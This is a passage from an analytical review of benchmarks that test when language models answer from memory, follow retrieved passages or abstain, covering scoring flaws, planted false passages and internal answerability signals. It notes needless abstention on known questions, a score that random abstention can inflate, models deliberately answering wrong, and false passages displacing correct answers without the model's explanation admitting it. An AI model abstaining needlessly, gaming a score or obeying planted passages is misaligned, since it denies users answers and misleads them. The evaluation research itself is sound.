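Because the filter keeps only irrelevant passages with which the model failed all ten times, an evaluator can calculate the passage-only prompt's scores in advance. Per 100 items, it should get the 50 with relevant passages right and the other 50 wrong. Half of those 50 wrong answers are to known questions and half to unknown ones, so *N*₁ = 50, *N*₂ = 25 and *N*₄ = 25. Then

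- accuracy = 50/100 = 50%
- precision = 50/(50 + 25 + 25) = 0.5
- recall = 50/(50 + 25) = 0.667
- answer F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.667 / (0.5 + 0.667) = 57.14

Kim and colleagues don't report this calculation, but all twelve of their results, from four models and three datasets, match it. Accuracy was within 0.2 points of 50%, and answer F1 was between 56.99 and 57.29. These results are almost useless for comparing the models, because a much stronger model would also score about 50%, provided enough questions remained after filtering.

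The filter usually removes a known question even if the model only occasionally answers it correctly with the irrelevant passage. Suppose a model given the Carrick Ness passage still answers "1871" on 20% of its attempts. The question survives only if the model fails all ten attempts, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the model answers correctly half the time, the probability is 0.1%. The filter also removes the question from the relevant-passage cell, because each question must have both passages.

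Other testbeds that don't select passages this way give very different results. When Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B known questions with three retrieved passages that lacked the answer, it answered 76.0% of them correctly. They used different questions, prompts and numbers of passages, but those differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 76% to almost zero.

The filter also makes it harder to compare methods fairly. With irrelevant passages, the passage-only prompt scores near zero on known questions, so almost any method that relies more on memory will look better. With relevant passages, it scores near 100%, so a method that relies more on the passage can barely improve on that. ACD raised accuracy from 49.95% to 62.39%, and nearly all of that gain must come from known questions with irrelevant passages. Context-aware decoding, which gives the passage more influence, scored 48.29%.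 It might help with passages that a model tends to misread or ignore, but the filter had removed most of those.

Kim and colleagues also ran a test without the filter, using a search program to choose one Wikipedia passage for each question. The table compares the Reliability Scores of Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

| Method | Filtered testbed | One retrieved passage |
|---|---|---|
| Passage-only prompt | 50.22 | 33.35 |
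| Context-aware decoding | 48.56 | 28.86 |
| Abstention prompt | 48.17 | 50.74 |
| ACD | 62.50 | 38.40 |
| CDA-M | 63.72 | 54.32 |

CDA-M scored higher than the other methods in the table in both tests, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the filter. But its lead over the abstention prompt shrank from 15.6 points to 3.6, and ACD went from far above the abstention prompt to far below it. The filter is probably not the only reason for these changes. The test with retrieved passages also had no labels for answerable questions, so it presumably counted every abstention toward coverage, and its questions were not balanced between known and unknown.

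Using the passage-only prompt as the baseline therefore exaggerates how much a method improves a model in ordinary use. Choosing irrelevant passages by their text would avoid this.

### The 2025 testbed

A second testbed, from the same group in Seoul, comes closer to this. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, tested 13 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on seven datasets. They counted a question as known if at least seven of ten closed-book replies were correct, instead of eight, and as unknown if none was. Each question came with four passages, which they tried one at a time:

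- the original passage, which contains the answer;
- a conflicting passage, in which Llama 3 70B had replaced the answer with a different one of the same type;
- a random passage;
- a retrieved passage, the search program's highest-ranked result that did not contain the answer.

The researchers did not require the model to fail with the random and retrieved passages, so a model that ignored them and answered from memory could stay in the test.

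Kim, Choi and colleagues also changed the cell for known questions with helpful passages. In the 2024 testbed, the passages in this cell agree with the model's memory. Kim, Choi and colleagues use only passages that conflict with it, and expect the model to follow the passage. If a model knows that the keepers lit the lamp in 1871 and the altered passage dates it to 1874, the correct reply is "1874". They assume that passages are always accurate and may be more recent than the model's training data. This makes sense for facts that change, such as who holds an office, but less sense for the date of a past event, where the altered passage is wrong. Because the cell measures different things in the two testbeds, its results are not comparable between them.

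The researchers told the models that the passage might not help, and that they could reply "unanswerable" if it didn't and they didn't know the answer either. They also gave two worked examples, one with an answer and one with an abstention. Still, Llama 3 70B abstained on 43.3% of known questions when the passage was useless. A question counted as known if the model had answered it correctly at least seven times in ten without a passage. Llama 3 8B abstained less often, on 22.2% of such questions from two datasets and 12.4% of those from the other five. So the larger model was not better at using its memory here, although overall Reliability Scores tended to rise with model size.

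Kim, Choi and colleagues then trained several of the smaller models on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Half the questions were known and half were unknown, and each was used with all four passages. One version learned to abstain when the question was unknown and the passage was useless, and another learned to answer every question. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the correct reply. The first figure in each pair is for the two datasets used in training, and the second is for the other five.

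| Cell and correct reply | Instruction only | Trained to always answer | Trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, conflicting passage: follow the passage | 45.4 / 53.3 | 82.5 / 80.2 | 84.9 / 85.2 |
| Unknown, helpful passage: answer | 55.5 / 60.6 | 77.1 / 76.3 | 77.3 / 76.8 |
| Known, useless passage: answer from memory | 67.3 / 75.4 | 94.5 / 86.6 | 76.7 / 67.2 |
| Unknown, useless passage: abstain | 49.7 / 36.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 56.0 |

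Learning to abstain improved results in every cell on the two familiar datasets. On the five unfamiliar ones, it raised justified abstentions from 36.6% to 56.0%, but accuracy on known questions with useless passages fell from 75.4% to 67.2%. The model had become more cautious even when it knew the answer, abstaining on 21.3% of those questions, up from 12.4%. An overall score would hide this loss by combining it with the gains elsewhere.

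The "unknown" labels in this testbed have a weakness too. When labeling questions, the researchers required a reply to match the reference answer exactly, but when grading the final test, they accepted any reply that contained it. A model that always wrote "in the year 1871" could be labeled as not knowing the date and then be marked correct on the final test. This may partly explain why Llama 3 8B, with the instruction only, correctly answered 7.4% of unknown questions with useless passages in the two training datasets.

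### Random abstention as a baseline

Kim, Choi and colleagues calculate the Reliability Score as Xu and colleagues defined it, counting every abstention toward coverage. In that form, it simplifies to

Reliability Score = accuracy + *A* × (1 − *A*)

The second term depends only on how often the model abstains, and is largest when it abstains on half of all questions. A model can therefore raise its score by abstaining at random. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right scores 0.5. If it instead abstained on a random quarter of the questions, its accuracy would fall to 0.375, but the second term would add 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, for a score of 0.5625.

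More generally, a model with accuracy *a* that always answers can reach a score of ((1 + *a*)/2)² through random abstention alone. Without an instruction to abstain, Llama 3 8B scored 0.453 on HotpotQA, so random abstention could have raised its score to 0.528. With the instruction, it scored 0.494, which is still below what random abstention would have achieved. After training to abstain, it scored 0.631, which is more than random abstention alone could have achieved.

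### The same four cells as training data

In *Divide-Then-Align*, the four cells determine which replies a model learns to prefer. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) builds on that method and also uses three retrieved passages per question. It adds two small classifiers to the model, one given only the question and one given the question with its passages. Each estimates which of the four cells an item belongs to and how strong the evidence is. Training gives more weight to items on which the classifiers disagree, provided the one given the passages is fairly certain.

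Shin and colleagues' formula compares the two classifiers only on whether the passages supply the answer, although the researchers describe disagreement between the two as a conflict between the model's memory and the passages. The classifier for the question alone does not receive the passages, so it has to predict from the question whether the search succeeded. The two classifiers could agree completely even if the answer in the model's memory was 1871 and the passage gave 1883.

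The three tests draw the boundaries of the cells differently:

| | Kim and colleagues | Kim, Choi and colleagues | Shin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct closed-book replies for "known" | 8–10 of 10 | 7–10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct closed-book replies for "unknown" | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0–9 of 10 |
| Passages given at once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| How a passage counts as useless | model fails ten times with it | random, or retrieved without the answer string | GPT-4o judges that it lacks the answer |
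| Known question, helpful passage | sources agree | sources conflict | passage supports the known answer |

When the passages are useless, the strict threshold in *ERA* means that training teaches the model to withhold some answers it nearly always gets right. The strict threshold in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* has the same drawback.

Shin and colleagues summarise their results with the harmonic mean of answer F1 and abstention F1. *ERA* scores 0.604 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.545 for Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.524 and 0.465 for the earlier method. For Qwen3 8B, almost all of the gain comes from answer F1, since abstention F1 rises only from 0.517 to 0.520.

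The results for single cells are less encouraging. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten without a passage. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 50.4% of known questions when given useless passages, and Qwen3 8B answered 60.6%. One likely reason is that "I don't know" was the preferred reply in 70% of the training examples.

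## What a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" each show

An evaluator wants to know what caused a reply. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into six outcomes, according to whether the model knows the answer and how it responds. The table applies this scheme to the Harrow Point question, asked with the passage about Carrick Ness.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
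|---|---|---|---|
| **Known question** | "1871", from memory | "1883", although the model gives 1871 without the passage | "I don't know", although the model gives 1871 without the passage |
| **Unknown question** | "1871", by a lucky guess | "1883", copied from the passage | "I don't know", correctly |

An evaluator can see whether a reply is right, wrong or "I don't know", but needs a closed-book test to tell whether the model knows the answer. Dong and colleagues call a question known if at least one of six closed-book replies is correct. When they prompted Llama 3 8B with worked examples but no passage, it answered only 65% of its known questions correctly, averaged over three datasets. This is partly because the label is lenient, since a model can earn it with one lucky reply.

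After training with their method, the figure rose to 74%. Dong and colleagues also report that truthfulness, the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and declines, rose from 41% to 46%. On TriviaQA, however, truthfulness was about 0.72 times the share of known questions answered correctly, both for their model and for the best earlier methods. We would expect a constant ratio if the models hardly ever declined, so the gain probably came from more right answers and is weak evidence about abstention.

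### Right answers

Basmov and colleagues' test showed that when the passage agrees with the model's memory, you can't tell from a right answer which one the model used. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested three models under this condition in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, and the models answered 93–99% of single-fact questions correctly. The researchers left this condition out of their main results, partly because they could not tell whether the models had used the passage or their memory.

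An evaluator can still learn something by comparing scores on the same questions with different texts. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, does this under four matched conditions, with the model, questions and scoring held fixed:

- **No evidence:** the model gets only the question.
- **Oracle evidence:** it also gets the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer, and nothing else.
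- **Full context:** it gets a long text that contains those passages among others.
- **Retrieved evidence:** it gets three excerpts of that text, chosen by a search program.

Let *S* be the average score under a condition, normally the F1 score for a short answer. The share of the possible benefit that a model recovers under condition *c* is

*R*(*c*) = (*S*(*c*) − *S*(no evidence)) / (*S*(oracle) − *S*(no evidence))

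In Xia's example, two systems both score 0.60 with a text, but their closed-book scores are 0.10 and 0.50, so the text added 0.50 to the first score and 0.10 to the second. If the oracle passages would bring both systems to 0.90, the first has recovered 62.5% of the possible benefit (0.50/0.80) and the second 25% (0.10/0.40). Subtracting the closed-book score doesn't by itself show how much of the possible benefit a system recovered. If two systems both gain 0.30, but the oracle passages would have added 0.40 for one and 0.80 for the other, the first has recovered 75% and the second 37.5%.

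Xia tested five open models. The table gives the scores of three of them on 200 synthetic questions and 200 from HotpotQA.

| Model and questions | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, synthetic | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B, synthetic | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 3 12B, synthetic | 0.000 | 0.514 | 0.845 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
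| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |
| Gemma 3 12B, HotpotQA | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 |

The models could answer almost none of the synthetic questions without a text, so nearly all their right answers depended on the text. With the full context, they recovered only 52–58% of the possible benefit. In a larger run of the synthetic test, that share fell from 79–100% with texts of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 15–16% with texts of 32,000, though the same models did well with the short excerpts.

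On HotpotQA, the full context worked better than the excerpts, which often lacked a fact that the question needed. Closed-book scores were also much higher. Qwen3-14B scored 0.558 with the excerpts and 0.301 with no text. The excerpts therefore added 0.257, so someone who saw only the 0.558 could easily credit them with about twice their actual effect.

The formula works only if the oracle passages raise the score. They didn't for 9 or 10 of the 38 groups into which Xia sorted the HotpotQA questions. These were all comparison questions, on which the models scored 0.70–0.78 without evidence. Xia leaves such groups out, so the recovered share describes only questions on which a text can help. Excerpts can also produce a higher score than the oracle passages, as they did for Qwen2.5-14B on the synthetic questions. Xia caps the share at 100% in such cases.

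An average can also hide losses. If a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 60% when it gets a passage, it may have gained ten correct answers per hundred questions and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 20 that it had answered correctly without the passage. Labels for each question distinguish these cases. Xia also says that the measure describes behaviour under a condition and doesn't identify what produced an individual answer.

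What a right answer shows depends on whether the question is known and whether the passage is sufficient. If the question is unknown, the passage is sufficient and the model repeatedly answers correctly, then the passage caused the right answers. It may have supplied the answer, or it may have prompted the model to recall one that it had stored but could not produce. If the question is known and the passage is useless, the answer came from memory. If the question is known and the passage is sufficient, an evaluator can conclude only that the model answers correctly when both memory and the passage are available.

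### Wrong answers

A passage may lead a model to give a wrong answer, or none, to a question it could otherwise answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that knows who directed *The Dark Knight* but is asked the question with an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. Citing Cheng and colleagues, the paper says that models disregard the answer they learned in over 60% of such cases.

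Their own claim is narrower. The "more than 60%" refers to scientific questions, and it covers irrelevant passages as well as ones that contradicted the model's knowledge or supplied only part of the answer. The irrelevant passages were still on related subjects. For example, a question about a person's occupation came with texts about other people's occupations.

Cheng and colleagues asked each model questions without a passage and kept only the facts it got right. They then gave the model one to four irrelevant documents and three choices: the right answer, a wrong answer of the same type, and "unknown". Even the neutral instruction was to combine the information with the model's own knowledge. One stronger instruction emphasized using that knowledge, and another required writing it down first. The table shows how often the models chose "unknown" on a set of single-fact questions.

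| Model | Neutral instruction | Pressed to use own knowledge | Told to state own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 23.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

Irrelevant passages can therefore stop a model from giving an answer it knows, even when they were not chosen for misleading it, as the passages that passed Kim and colleagues' filter were. But most of these failures were abstentions rather than wrong answers, and a change of instruction removed nearly all of them, so the models had not lost the knowledge. Some of the "known" facts were probably lucky guesses, since a model that avoids "unknown" has only two options left. The rates may be a poor guide to current models, because all six models date from 2024 and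 o1, the one trained to reason at length, was much less affected.

A false passage displaces known answers more directly. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, collected 3,629 questions about news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages for each. One supports the correct answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one lacks the answer. They labeled a question known if the model answered it correctly once without a passage. About half the questions concern events from before the models' training data ended, and five models answered these with three different prompts:

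- **Baseline** tells the model to use both sources and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes.
- **Verify** tells it to check the passage, to use it as the main basis for the answer, and to abstain if it is unreliable.
- **Adversarial-Aware** warns that the passage may be misleading and gives the model's own knowledge priority.

The next table shows how often each model gave the planted answer when it had the false passage.

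| Model | Known: Baseline | Known: Verify | Known: Adversarial-Aware | Unknown: Baseline | Unknown: Verify | Unknown: Adversarial-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 68.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% | 76.4% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
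| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% | 53.8% | 94.9% | 44.0% |

Every model gave the planted answer less often when it knew the right one, but knowing it was far from full protection. GPT-5.1 had 1,422 known questions and 403 unknown ones. With the Baseline prompt, it gave the planted answer to about 471 of the known questions and 308 of the unknown ones. About 60% of these wrong answers were on questions it had answered correctly without a passage. With the Verify prompt, the share was 73%.

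Adversarial-Aware also recovered most of the displaced correct answers. GPT-5.1 answered 552 questions correctly with Baseline but gave the planted answer with Verify. With Adversarial-Aware, it answered 546 of those correctly again. For o4-mini, the figure was 611 of 707.

Asking a model to explain itself may not reveal that a passage has displaced its correct answer. Lai and Huang took 31 questions about more recent events on which o4-mini had given up a correct answer under Verify. They asked the model to write down what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the false answer again in 27 cases, and its explanations neither mentioned the earlier answer nor pointed out a conflict.

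The evidence is limited because a single closed-book reply decides whether a question counts as known, the prompts differ in more than one respect, and Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and graded the replies. As a second judge, GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample of 200 grades, but no person checked the grades. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Even so, grading errors could hardly explain why changing the prompt recovers 546 of 552 answers.

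Jeripity Venkata's own experiment supports the point about instructions. He gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, a question preceded by one false sentence. When told to rely only on the document, they followed the sentence nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it 6–71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also depended on what the model had said earlier. GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time when the false sentence came with the question, but 84.0% when the model had first given its own answer. Some of the facts were obscure, so these rates mix questions the models knew the answers to with questions they didn't.

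A wrong answer is evidence of ignorance only if the model is trying to answer correctly. A model that makes little effort, or gives a wrong answer on purpose, can produce the same reply as one that doesn't know.

A wrong answer by itself shows only that the model did not produce the right one with this passage and this prompt. The evidence for whether the model knows the answer comes from its closed-book replies. If the question counts as known based on those replies, the evaluator can usually rule out ignorance and look for the cause of the error in the passage or the instructions.

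### Abstentions

Instructions can make a model answer "I don't know" even when the passage contains the answer, so this response doesn't reliably show what the model knows. In *FutureBench*, GPT-5.1 was given a true passage and answered 92.3% of the older questions correctly with the Baseline prompt, but 62.5% with Verify. Of the 550 answers that were correct with Baseline but not with Verify, 536 became abstentions. Irrelevant passages can have a similar effect. In Kim, Choi and colleagues' test, Llama 3 70B abstained on 43.3% of the known questions when given such passages.

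Models also fail to abstain when they should. On questions about events after its training data ended, GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered 4.8% without a passage. When given a passage that lacked the answer, it abstained on 27.0%. It therefore answered at least 68% of the questions even though it had not answered them correctly without a passage and the passage didn't contain the answer.

Questions that nobody can answer show the influence of training more clearly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. In one question, the model must work out how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. No model can know the weight, so if one abstains and another doesn't, the difference can't come from what they know about this dog.

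Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on abstention. Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions from which the researchers had removed necessary information, although reasoning training had improved accuracy on the answerable ones.

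They also followed the open Tülu 3 models through training. Training on example replies and on human preferences increased abstention on most kinds of question, but the example replies sharply reduced it when the context lacked a necessary detail. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention overall. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased it again. A small language model judged which replies were abstentions and was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample, so modest differences between models are less certain than these broad patterns.

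Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models often wrote down doubts before giving a definite answer. They used mathematics problems that researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition, and told five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on only 17–54% of the problems. In other cases they invented what was missing, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or kept reasoning until they ran out of space.

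Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In over half the cases where the model had originally run out of space, it abstained correctly at one or more of these points. It could often explain what was wrong with the problem too, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had asked it why the problem was unanswerable. By the end of the reasoning, probes trained on the models' hidden states distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy in most models, where chance is 50%. A model may already have written that information is missing by then, so the probes may partly have picked up doubts stated in the text.

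The probes were useful, whatever they detected. Liu and colleagues used them to decide when to interrupt a model and encourage it to abstain. The weakest model then abstained on 60.9% of unsolvable problems, up from 16.9%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only about one percentage point.

### Signals inside the model

Other researchers have looked for a signal of answerability before a model writes anything. Unlike a search for hidden knowledge, this doesn't ask whether the model has stored the answer, only whether its internal state distinguishes questions it should answer from those it should decline. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four datasets of questions with passages. They averaged the hidden states for answerable and unanswerable questions and took the difference:

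**v** = (mean state for unanswerable questions) − (mean state for answerable questions)

They calculated one such direction for each layer and for several positions just before the reply, then kept the one that most increased the probability of a reply beginning with "un", as in "unanswerable". A new question's score is how far its hidden state points along **v**.

The score classified questions with an F1 of 76–96%, depending on the model and dataset. A conventional probe did slightly better on its training dataset. But on other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2% for the probe and 7.4% for the direction. This suggests that the direction depends less on the quirks of one dataset.

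When Lavi and colleagues added enough of **v** to the hidden states, the models abstained in 96% of cases, and when they removed it, the models tended to answer even without support. The first result shows that a model can abstain with no change in its stored knowledge or in the passage. But "unanswerable" here means that the passage lacks the answer. One such question asks when the NBA introduced the three-point line, which a model may well know. The direction is therefore better evidence that models detect when an answer is missing from the passage than when it is missing from memory.

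Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice itself in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before writing a reply, a model scores every token that could come first. They subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention from the highest score among all others:

Δ = (best score for starting an answer) − (best score for starting an abstention)

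A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering, and its sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. Averaged over three benchmarks, Δ was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, but it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions. The models had some information that a question was unanswerable, but not enough of it affected the reply.

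Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward layer, the main components of these networks, and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question while pushing every gate first open and then closed. Components whose gates resisted this pressure mattered to the decision. In the median model, these were 5.2% of all components. Those that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and often did not overcome the earlier push towards answering.

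The researchers suggest that the late signals are too weak, but one of their results doesn't fit that explanation well. Multiplying the components that favour answering by ten almost eliminated needless abstentions, whereas multiplying those that favour abstaining by a thousand hardly reduced unsupported answers. A small classifier that used the selected components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ. Some of that gain might come from moving the cut-off away from zero, which also helped with Villuri and colleagues' yes/no answers.

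### How much an abstention should count

An "I don't know" response shows that, given its training and the prompt, the model's tendency to decline was stronger than its tendency to answer. An evaluator can use the response as evidence of ignorance only if they know how often the model also responds this way to questions whose answers it knows.

In Kim, Choi and colleagues' tests with useless passages, Llama 3 8B declined to answer 36.6% of unknown questions and 12.4% of known ones before it was trained to abstain. If there are equal numbers of both, the probability that an abstention comes from an unknown question is 36.6 / (36.6 + 12.4), or roughly 75%. After the training, the rates were 56.0% and 21.3%, which gives a probability of roughly 72%. The trained model abstained much more often, but each abstention was no better as evidence that the question was unknown.

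The mix of questions matters just as much. If the model knows the answers to 80% of the questions, the same calculation with the rates from before training gives only a 42% probability that the model doesn't know the answer when it abstains, so most of its abstentions would be on questions it could have answered.

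## Why the method is harder to apply to several passages

When a search system gives a model five passages instead of one, the evidence for an answer may lie in any one of them, in several together or in none, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. One combination has no passages, which a closed-book question tests, and five have a single passage. The other 26 have two or more passages, and a one-passage test doesn't cover them.

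An evaluator could ask the question with every combination of passages, but at ten replies per combination, this would take 320 replies per question with five passages and 10,240 with ten. Giving the whole set one label, such as "sufficient", takes much less work but doesn't show how the set supplies the answer. A model can overlook one of five passages and still answer if they all give the date of the Harrow Point lamp, but if the date follows only from two passages read together, the model has to use both.

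### When the answer needs both the passage and memory

The same problem can arise with a single passage, because the model's memory is another source. Suppose an evaluator asks in which city the director of *The Keeper's Year*, an invented film, was born. The model has learned that Ana Morel, the equally fictional director, was born in Lisbon, but it has never learned who made the film. The passage reads: "Ana Morel directed *The Keeper's Year* in the summer of 2019."

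- From the passage, the model can learn that the director is Ana Morel.
- From memory, it can recall that Ana Morel was born in Lisbon.
- Together, these facts give the answer, Lisbon.

The model fails the question closed-book because it doesn't know who directed the film. The passage isn't sufficient either, because it doesn't mention a city. The four-cell table therefore classifies this item as one where the correct reply is "I don't know", even though "Lisbon" is correct and the model has good grounds for it.

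The filter that Kim and colleagues use drops this item if the model answers "Lisbon" even once in ten tries. If the model fails every time, the filter keeps the item but wrongly labels it unanswerable, so "I don't know" gets full credit even though the model has only failed to connect two facts. The 2025 testbed from Seoul classifies a retrieved passage as useless if it lacks the answer string, so it would keep the item and count "Lisbon" as an error.

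The passage may instead give Morel's birthplace, while the model remembers who directed the film. The passage then contains "Lisbon", and the model may answer correctly every time. The filter labels the question unknown and the passage relevant. These labels attribute the whole answer to the passage, although a model that didn't know the director could not have used the passage to answer.

One-passage tests that use HotpotQA include questions that need two linked facts, and a 100-word extract that contains the answer can easily leave out the connecting fact. Kim and colleagues check that the model answers reliably with each extract, but a model can pass that check by recalling the missing fact or, when the question asks for a city, by choosing the only city in the extract. Between 3,400 and 3,614 HotpotQA items passed all the filters for Llama 3 8B, depending on the random seed, and their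 labels don't show whether an extract contains both facts or only one.

A more exact scheme would label each needed fact separately. A fact can be in memory, in the text, in both or in neither, so a question that needs *m* facts has 4ᵐ possible cells. The question is answerable in the 3ᵐ cells where every fact is in memory, the text or both. In 3ᵐ − 2 × 2ᵐ + 1 of those cells, answering requires both memory and the text.

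| Facts needed | Cells | Answerable | Answerable only by combining memory and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 12 |

The original four-cell table is the first row. It treats every answer as resting on one fact, so it has no cell for combined evidence.

Even this scheme would not show whether a given model can combine the facts it has. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImplicitHop* with questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They switched reasoning off and used only questions for which a model could supply each fact separately. When the prompt contained both facts, with invented names and mixed with decoys, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined them correctly every time. When the models had to recall both facts, they answered 37–64% of questions correctly, depending on the model, and at most 12% when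 they had to recall four facts.

In another condition, the prompt used real names and stated facts that the models already knew. Accuracy on chains of six facts was 36–71% in this condition, compared with 4–29% when the models could rely only on the prompt. Detkov and colleagues did not test questions that need one fact from the prompt and another from memory, so their results don't give a success rate for the film question. Reasoning would probably raise that rate, because the model could write down the director's name before recalling the city.

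*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) is closer to the film question. It removes the first needed fact from the text when the model already knows it. Accuracy on two-step questions fell in most settings, and models drew on memory even when told to use only the text. *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024) trains new facts into models to be sure what they know, then gives them incomplete or irrelevant documents. But it reports that getting models to store and recall those facts is difficult.

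### Finding some of the evidence and finding all of it

When a question needs facts from several documents, a search program usually finds only some of the facts. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues measured this in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), using questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. The ten highest-ranked extracts contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

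A gap like this is expected. If the program finds each fact independently with probability *p*, it finds at least one of *m* facts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ and all of them with probability *p*ᵐ. When the probability of finding at least one is 82%, the probability of finding all of them is 33% for two facts and 8% for three. The measured 19% lies between these values. If every fact on the annotators' list is really necessary, an evaluator who called a set of extracts helpful whenever it contained at least one of those facts would be wrong about 63% of the questions and would mistake many search failures for reading failures.

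On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly with the ten extracts and 86% with a long text containing all the needed articles and 20 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 48% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 44% to 78%. This indicates that much of the difficulty lay in finding the evidence, though the comparison isn't like for like because the search program had to choose from 609 articles. The models also did better with the extracts than the 19% would lead us to expect, so they must often have answered correctly without the full evidence, either from memory, by guessing or because some listed facts weren't needed.

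Banerjee and colleagues also ask models to cite the lines that support an answer, and count a reply as fully correct only if both the answer and the citations are right. In one of their tests, a long text includes the detail that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, and the model must say who cannot eat Brandade. The model has to know that Brandade contains fish, so it needs both the text and its memory, as it does for the film question.

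In another version, a second line states the connecting fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the character 64.6% of the time but the connecting line only 21.4% of the time, while GPT-5 cited the character line 95.1% of the time and the connecting line 98.6%. A missing citation is hard to interpret here because the model may have missed the line, or it may have recalled the fact from training and not needed the line.

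### Scores without labels

Kim and colleagues reported only the Reliability Score for their test with retrieved passages because they could not determine which questions were answerable. Without that information, an evaluator can't tell a needless abstention (*N*₃) from a justified one (*N*₅), and both F1 scores depend on this distinction. The Reliability Score, as printed, requires only the number of correct answers and the total number of abstentions, which an evaluator can count from the replies alone.

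Because the labels are missing, the retrieval test also counts a lucky guess on an unanswerable question as correct, while the controlled test counts it as an error. This problem already existed with only one retrieved passage per question, and a second passage would have added to it.

A common shortcut is to search the passages for the answer. *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) treats a question as unanswerable if none of the five highest-ranked documents contains the answer string. This rule doesn't account for what the model already knows, and it would mislabel the film question. It also becomes less reliable as passages are added. If a useless passage has a 5% chance of containing the string by accident, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five such passages contains it.

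### Using dates to decide what is answerable

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by using dates. Its 1,000 questions are based on the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*. Models could search only the pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, which contain the answers to 700 questions. The other 300, such as how many armor points copper horse armor provides, are about things whose pages appeared later. If a model's training also ended before those pages appeared, the answer is not in the passages, the model's memory or any combination of the two.

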